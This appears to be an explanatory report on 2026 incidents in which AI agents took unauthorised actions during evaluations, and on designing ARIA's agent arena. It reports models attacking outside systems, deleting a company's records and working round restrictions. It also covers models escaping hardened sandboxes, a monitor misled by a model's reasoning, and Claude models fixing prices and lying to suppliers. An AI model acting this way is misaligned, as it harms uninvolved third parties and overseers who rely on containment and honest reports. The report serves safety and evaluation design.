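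Describing the environment correctly is not enough to prevent unauthorised actions either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took a series of unauthorised actions online.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted sensitive forms when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Some cases came from its staff's ordinary use of the model, so the risk extends beyond tests that ask a model to hack something.

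### Harm to people outside the test

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, one team's attacks could slow its rivals' computers, but those rivals had agreed to take part. Neither Hugging Face, nor Modal's customer, nor the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted had agreed to be part of a test, and they had no access to the logs that would have shown who was responsible. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August, when it was gathering transcripts to share with METR.

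Whether other models would do the same seems to depend partly on their training. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. This fits OpenAI's finding that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model.

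In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly wrote that the situation was fake in some way. The rates therefore do not measure how often these models would harm systems they had good reason to think were real.

### New safeguards and how well they work

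The July evaluations ran without the protections OpenAI applies to its public products or the monitors it uses elsewhere to read models' chains of thought. OpenAI now requires these monitors in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After any alert of the most serious kind, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

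By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models offline. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

Anthropic introduced monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for internal evaluations.

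A 35-second halt would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI's security alerts did not lead it to the agents until the 19th, eight days after the main attack began. Automatic detection matters more than a fast halt. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so the calculation resembles testing a defence against an attack its designers have already seen.

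Anthropic tested two existing monitors on its first three incidents. One blocks dangerous actions as they happen, and the other reviews transcripts afterwards.

| Incident | Actions the blocking monitor would have stopped | Result of the later review |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed, with about 1% of actions flagged |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught, with about 50% of actions flagged during the attack |
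| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but probably only because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

The review missed Mythos 5 because the model's chain of thought led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Removing it everywhere would not solve the problem, because the monitor caught the internal research model through what that model had written. Anthropic also found that its newer monitors for sandbox escapes, built after the incidents, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

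OpenAI ran a harder test by having its strongest models attack its new containment. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI then resumed frontier training with stronger defences. The test provides better evidence than replaying July's transcripts because the models could look for weaknesses that nobody had thought of, although OpenAI supplied both the models and the defences.

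## Designing an arena for agents that negotiate and pay, from 2026

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone in July 2026, but Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) plans to deliberately bring together agents with different owners, let them pay one another, and reward other teams for attacking them. ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs Webinar 1* explains that agents should be secure in places where other agents may be hostile.

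The Scaling Trust Arena will be a physical space in the UK where agents run organisations in a small economy. According to ARIA, the agents will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with the engineering company Amodo Design, BT6, and Andon Labs, which ran the vending machine contests. BT6's *Frontier AI Red Team* describes the group as a collective of AI hackers led by an anonymous researcher called Pliny the Liberator.

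### How the plan has changed

ARIA's *Request for Proposal*, published in March 2026 to find a partner, described a more conventional contest. In each challenge, agents would receive a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on revealing certain data, and then deal with one another. Red teams would ignore the task and try only to make other agents break their policies.

| | March 2026 plan | Present plan |
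|---|---|---|
| **Opening** | October 2026 | Early 2027 |
| **Setting** | Digital first, with physical challenges later | A physical space in the UK |
| **Agents' work** | Separate challenges, which ARIA could add or retire each quarter | Running organisations that trade and sell to real customers |
| **Prizes** | £250,000 a quarter (tentative) and £1 million a season | A pool of several million pounds |

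In February, before the March plan, ARIA had already listed an "autonomous business" among its possible challenges, in which an agent would deal with suppliers, manufacturers and customers to sell a product at a profit. In another, much narrower challenge, agents would earn points for finding which items their private data had in common, and lose points if any of them learned anything more. Cryptographers already know how to do this, so organisers could tell exactly whether an agent had succeeded. It is harder to tell how much good security contributes to a shop's profit, which also depends on its location, its stock and the weather.

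ARIA has released an initial specification and is collecting comments on it through Discord. The rules may therefore change again before the opening, so the March plan is best read as a starting point.

### Combining utility and security

ARIA planned in March to plot each agent's utility (how well it completes tasks) against its security (how well it follows its policies). The plot would show the trade-off between the two, but ARIA would also need a rule for deciding who gets £1 million.

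Suppose three agents, Refuser, Leaker and Balanced, each take part in 100 sessions. Refuser rejects every deal. Leaker agrees to almost anything and often reveals secrets. Balanced completes half its tasks and breaks a policy in a fifth of its sessions. Utility is the share of sessions in which an agent completes its task, and security is the share in which it follows all its policies.

| Agent | Utility | Security | Sum | Product | Utility, if security is at least 0.75 |
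|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaker | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 0.38 | Excluded |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If utility and security are added, Leaker wins, and Refuser gets half the maximum score for doing nothing. Multiplying them gives Refuser zero, but only because utility can fall to zero. If ARIA multiplied $(1 + \text{utility})$ by $(1 + \text{security})$, Refuser would get 2 points out of 4. An idle system could also earn half the maximum in the Cyber Grand Challenge final.

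Balanced has only a slightly higher product than Leaker. If Leaker kept its policies in 45% of sessions instead of 40%, its product would be 0.43 and it would win, although it would still leak in most sessions. A minimum security level rules this out. But if the organisers set the minimum at 0.90, they would exclude Balanced too, and Refuser would win without making a deal.

A minimum also makes luck more important. An agent that keeps its policies 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of falling below 75% in 100 sessions, and less than a 1% chance in 400. ARIA's February plan allowed for repeating challenges to obtain statistically significant results, and a strict minimum would make repeating them necessary.

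The safest of these choices is to exclude agents below a moderate minimum and rank the others by the product, so that they still gain by becoming more secure. ARIA could also withhold the prize if the winner does no better than ARIA's own simple agent.

Breaches should be weighted by the harm they do. Otherwise an agent could protect a hundred small secrets, lose one large one and score 99%, much as Kerr and Cohen's cheats were honest in small sales and dishonest in large ones. The physical Arena also needs a separate security score, because ranking on profit alone would miss breaches that harm only other people. If a shop's agent gives away customers' addresses, for example, the customers bear the loss and the shop's profit may not change. ARIA suggests that security may eventually reduce to usefulness, since an insecure agent becomes less useful over time, but this is plausible mainly when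 the agent's owner bears the loss.

### The organisers' attacks and the rivals' attacks

In March, ARIA planned to enter its own baseline red team. This is a good idea because rivals' attacks alone gave entrants in the Cyber Grand Challenge final little reason to defend themselves.

A fixed list of attacks would let ARIA compare results from one quarter to the next, but defences that stop every listed attack can still fail against an attacker who adapts. The baseline red team should therefore also include an automated attacker that changes its messages after each failure and gets the same number of attempts against every agent. ARIA should publish both results separately from the success rate of rival red teams, which will depend on who enters.

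The number of attackers also affects which strategy wins. Suppose an agent gains £10 from each honest deal, and an attack succeeds against it 5% of the time and costs it £200. A meeting with an attacker then costs it £10 on average. If $a$ is the share of attackers among the agents it meets, dealing with everyone earns

$$10(1-a) - 10a = 10 - 20a$$

pounds per meeting. That is £8 when a tenth of the others are attackers and nothing when half are. With more attackers than that, the agent does better by refusing to deal. Organisers could make either openness or caution look wise simply by admitting more or fewer red teams, so they should test agents with several different shares of attackers.

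Rewarding red teams gives owners another way to cheat. An owner could enter ten weak businesses with the same secret flaw, then enter a red team that "discovers" it ten times. DARPA expected something similar, so its qualifier gave no credit for defeating rivals' patches. ARIA could pay in full only for attacks that work on its own baseline agents or on well-ranked agents from several owners. Each discovery should also earn only one reward, however many agents it defeats.

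### One owner with several businesses

The March plan lists Sybil attacks on the leaderboard as a threat. The helper programs in Southampton's prisoner's dilemma entry needed a password to recognize their leader, but businesses can help each other just by overpaying.

An owner can run a main business and $k$ feeder businesses, each of which overpays the main business by $t$. This raises the main business's recorded profit by $kt$ and lowers the feeders' combined profit by the same amount, so the owner loses nothing. For example, suppose that without the overpayments the main business would make £1,000 and the feeders would break even, while the best rival makes £1,500. If six feeders each overpay by £100, the main business records £1,600 and wins.

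| Rule | Cheat's result | Rival's result | Extra cost to the cheat | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | £1,600 | £1,500 | None | Cheat |
| Rank owners by average profit per business | £143 | £1,500 | None | Rival |
| Refundable deposit of £200 per business | £1,600 | £1,500 | About £15 in lost interest | Cheat |
| Entry fee of £200 per business | £1,600 | £1,500 | £1,200 | Cheat |
| Random matching | £1,100 on average | £1,500 | None | Rival |

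Ranking by owner works best because transfers between an owner's businesses cancel out. The score should be the average across those businesses, since a total would favour anyone who ran many mediocre ones. The average has to include closed businesses, or an owner could raise it by moving money out of some businesses and closing them before the final count.

This remedy fails if the organisers don't know who owns what. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* allows each participant only one registration, but such a rule needs identity checks, at least before anyone receives a prize. Even these checks don't solve the problem completely, because seven separate owners could agree to feed one business and split £1 million, for about £140,000 each. The feeders would have a good reason to stay loyal, since each would give up £100 to earn that share.

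Deposits do little to deter feeders when the prize is large. The lost interest in the table assumes a 5% rate and a three-month wait. The entry fee would have to exceed £166,000 per business to make six feeders cost more than £1 million. That would also keep out most honest teams, and ARIA wants anyone in the world to be able to enter.

With random matching, organisers assign each business's trading partners at random. In the table, the main business makes ten sales to businesses drawn from 60 others, so it meets a feeder once on average. Without a limit on overpayments, six feeders can restore the original advantage by each overpaying by £600. If the organisers also limit overpayments to £100, the owner needs 31 feeders instead of six to overtake the rival. Random matching also stops businesses from choosing suppliers they trust, an ability the Arena ought to test.

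A more direct remedy is to limit $t$ when calculating scores. If the main business sells a £20 part to a feeder for £120, the organisers can count only £20. Tax authorities use a similar rule when companies trade with their own subsidiaries. The limit works well for standard goods but less well for unique services, which have no normal price.

Real customers make this correction more important. An owner could give friends £600 to spend in the shop on a worthless item, and the money would come back as profit. A register of businesses would not reveal this. If the organisers counted only normal prices, the friends would have to buy real goods, and the owner would lose what the stock had cost. ARIA should therefore correct the prices, rank owners by their average and check the identity of prizewinners.

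### Unfamiliar scenarios and partners

ARIA planned to measure how well each agent performed across different challenges, but only as a secondary metric. Entrants will probably neglect that metric if the prize depends on something else. In a small economy with the same few businesses, an owner could instead tune an agent to its neighbours' habits, as some TAC entrants tuned theirs to the qualifying round.

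Concordia's organisers tested agents with partners they had never met, and ARIA could do the same inside a running economy. For part of each quarter, it could introduce suppliers and buyers that no entrant had seen. It could also change a condition without warning, for example by making a supplier fail to deliver. The prize should depend partly on results from these periods. All businesses need to face the same change, though, or one may lose just because its supplier was the one that failed.

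### Public metrics and checked results

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, secret measurements led honest teams to make poor decisions. ARIA wants the Arena's software to be open source, so entrants could read the scoring code. ARIA would then need to hide only the reference attacks, new partners and dates of unannounced changes.

Organisers should also tell the agents the rules, so that the agents don't go looking for them as OpenAI's did in July. Organisers also need to verify what the agents did.

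Under the March plan, agents would report which tasks they completed after each challenge. The organisers should compare these reports with bank records and, for physical tasks, with sensors that the agents can't alter.

Some tasks will turn out to be impossible without breaking a policy. An agent that correctly says so should get credit, or agents will learn to break policies. That credit needn't help Refuser much. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, Refuser's utility and product would both rise to 0.10, still far below Balanced's product of 0.40.

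### Baseline agents and the source of progress

ARIA planned to enter one baseline agent, but three would be more informative: one that refuses every deal, one that follows simple fixed rules for prices and payments, and one that runs an ordinary language model without special defences. The agent that refuses every deal would show whether the scoring rewards doing nothing. The rule-based agent matters because simple programs from the organisers have beaten elaborate entries, as MetroCat did in TAC's market design game.

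ARIA also wants the Arena to show the impact of its programme by tracking agents over time. Better results will not be enough for that, because AI companies keep releasing models that are harder to attack. Suppose the security score rises from 40 to 66 in a year, and ARIA runs the two missing combinations:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| **Old security tools** | 40 | 60 |
| **New security tools** | 45 | 66 |

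In this invented case, the new tools added only 5 or 6 points, and the new model accounted for most of the improvement. ARIA can run such a comparison only if the old model is still available, so at least one baseline should use a model whose weights ARIA can download and keep.

ARIA is paying other teams to build open-source agents and components as basic infrastructure for everyone in the Arena. This should help small teams, but a flaw in a popular component would affect many businesses at once. The MIT negotiation contest had this problem because all its agents ran on one model. Some baseline agents should use different components so that organisers can tell whether a failure is general or comes from a shared component.

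Money will affect the ranking as well. In February, ARIA proposed computing credits, hardware kits and grants for smaller teams. In March, it said the Arena would not guarantee fairness between entrants with different computing budgets. ARIA could still rerun the leading agents with equal budgets before announcing which method was best.

### Containing agents that run elsewhere

Under ARIA's March plan, entrants' agents would run on outside systems and connect to the Arena. This would let teams use any design and keep their code private, but it would also weaken containment. The organisers could freeze an agent's account, close its connection or lock a machine, but they couldn't switch the agent off or read its chain of thought. They would also have trouble telling whether a person was secretly giving it instructions.

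Red teams need a precise list of what they may attack. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because its instructions did not define its targets. In the Arena, a rival's agent may be a legitimate target, but the customers, the bank and the building's heating system are not. All of them will be real, so telling agents that everything is a simulation would be false and dangerous.

Spending limits can cap how much of their own money agents lose. If 40 agents each control an account with no more than £500, they can lose at most £20,000. These limits don't cap the harm from stolen data, but organisers could reduce that risk by letting customers pay without giving their names and by filling the businesses' private records with invented people.

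The March plan also mentions a possible safe harbour, a legal arrangement that would protect ARIA's partner if an entrant's agent caused harm within the intended scope of a challenge. That might make a partner easier to find, but it would not compensate a harmed customer. ARIA should set aside money to compensate outsiders and give them a way to report harm. Before the arena opens, ARIA should rehearse a complete shutdown with every business running, since systems in the AI Cyber Challenge passed smaller rehearsals and then failed under the full workload.

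### Releasing logs and agents

ARIA intends to publish results and transcripts under a permissive licence. Its February plan was to release material after 60 days by default, with delays for unfixed vulnerabilities. It also planned to ask entrants to publish their agents after competing. This goes further than Gray Swan, which promises only aggregated findings in *Machine in the Middle*. Full records would let other researchers check the scores and rerun contests with new rules, as they did with TAC's agents.

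A sixty-day delay before transcripts are published may be too short. If the delay runs from each session, a transcript from the first day of a quarter would become public about a month before the quarter ended. Rivals could use it to learn a business's lowest price or copy a red team's attack. The March plan lists the theft of other participants' strategies as a threat. Waiting until the end of a season would protect entrants, but urgent vulnerabilities should be reported privately to the affected developers at once.

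ARIA should also require entrants to release a working agent before they receive a prize, to avoid gaps like those in TAC's collection. The organisers should log payments, messages and machine actions on a system that agents cannot write to.

### Banning collusion or measuring it

Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Anthropic's Claude models coordinated prices in Andon Labs' simulations far more often than other leading models. The Claude models also lied to suppliers and made up quotes from competitors. One Mythos model made a rival depend on it for wholesale goods and could then dictate the rival's prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was "basically clean" and won its round by charging less.

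These results support measuring collusion. Andon Labs learned about the behaviour because its rules did not prohibit it, and an outright ban might only have taught the agents to hide it. GPT-5.5 won without colluding, which shows that a cartel isn't always the best way to win, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the $2.15 minimum price for drinks. A test of one model is weak evidence about the next, so the measurements have to continue.

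The case for a ban is stronger when customers are real, because they could overpay without having agreed to take part in an experiment on price-fixing. ARIA worries that teaching agents cryptography could help them collude against people. Its February plan also lists hidden communication as one of the new abilities agents may have. If agents can communicate secretly, monitoring their messages would not be enough, and the organisers would have to look for prices that stay high without a rise in costs.

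A reasonable compromise is to ban price agreements in the physical Arena and study them in a simulated copy. ANAC's separate collusion track covered only agents with the same owner. ARIA's track should include agents with different owners and vary the penalties, so researchers can see what makes an agreement break down. Profits from collusion should not count towards the main prize.

### Stable rules or frequent change

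If the rules stay the same, ARIA can compare results over time, and businesses have a chance to earn a reputation. But entrants also have time to overfit, and a loophole can dominate the contest, as first-day orders did in TAC's supply chain game. Frequent changes make both problems less likely. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, for example, participants received new targets every week. But a business that signs a three-month contract with a supplier can't adapt to new rules every week.

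ARIA could keep a fixed set of tasks and reference attacks for a whole season and replace the others each quarter. Results on the fixed set would show progress, and a drop in scores on the new tasks would suggest overfitting. Payment and ownership rules should change only between seasons, except to close a serious loophole.

Someone then has to decide what counts as serious, and a mid-season change could move £1 million from one team to another. In February, ARIA proposed an oversight board from universities, industry and civil society that would rule on changes to challenges. By March, the plan instead had a safety committee that would give independent opinions. Entrants would find it easier to trust a board with the power to decide, especially since ARIA also funds some of the tools they may use.

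### Real money or simulation

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) distinguishes permeable agent economies, connected to the human economy, from impermeable ones, separate from it. The Arena will be permeable because its businesses sell to real people.

Success in a simulation does not guarantee success in real trade, which removes many of the arena's quirks. A bank won't round payments in an agent's favour, and customers behave in ways no programmer anticipated. Andon Labs' simulated businesses often made good profits, but its San Francisco shop was losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a report by the local news site SFGate.

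But a real shop can have its own quirks. At Andon Labs' shop, customers have to call the agent, Luna, to complete a purchase. Sources reports that this isn't technically necessary, and that the company wants people to experience paying an AI. That may attract some customers and put off others, so the shop's takings would be a poor guide to how an AI manager would do in an ordinary shop. The Arena could also attract people who come for the experience, so it would help to record who returns after a first visit.

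Simulations are cheaper and safer than trials with real money, and organisers can run a simulated year many times. They suit tests of dangerous attacks and questions that need large samples. Trials with real money are most useful afterwards, to check whether a defence that worked in simulation still works with customers, delays and broken machines. The March plan followed roughly this order. If the Arena now opens with physical businesses, ARIA should keep a simulated version running alongside them.

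### Open tournament or controlled experiment

Tournaments are good at producing strategies that their organisers didn't expect. Nobody at DARPA planned for teams to delete the padding from their programs, and an experimenter who chose the strategies in advance would not have tested that tactic. Large prizes also attract people with no research funding.

They are much worse at explaining results. If the most profitable business in the Arena uses a new payment check, it may have won because of the check, a better model, a popular product or a position near the door. The physical economy will run only once, so nobody can replay the season without the check.

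A controlled experiment can isolate the cause, but it may need many trials. If a defence reduces the success rate of attacks from 20% to 10%, researchers need about 200 attacks each with and without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A simulator could run all 400 in a day, but a shop that receives five attacks a week would need about 80 weeks, and the attackers and models would have changed by then.

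ARIA funded short preliminary research projects between December 2025 and February 2026, including some on the Arena's design. It could set aside part of each quarter for experiments with the agents that entrants release. Researchers would remove the payment check from the winning agent, add it to several losing ones and run them all in the simulated economy. In the physical Arena, they could switch the check on and off in randomly chosen weeks. This would provide weaker evidence, because red teams might notice the pattern and save their attacks for the weeks without the check.
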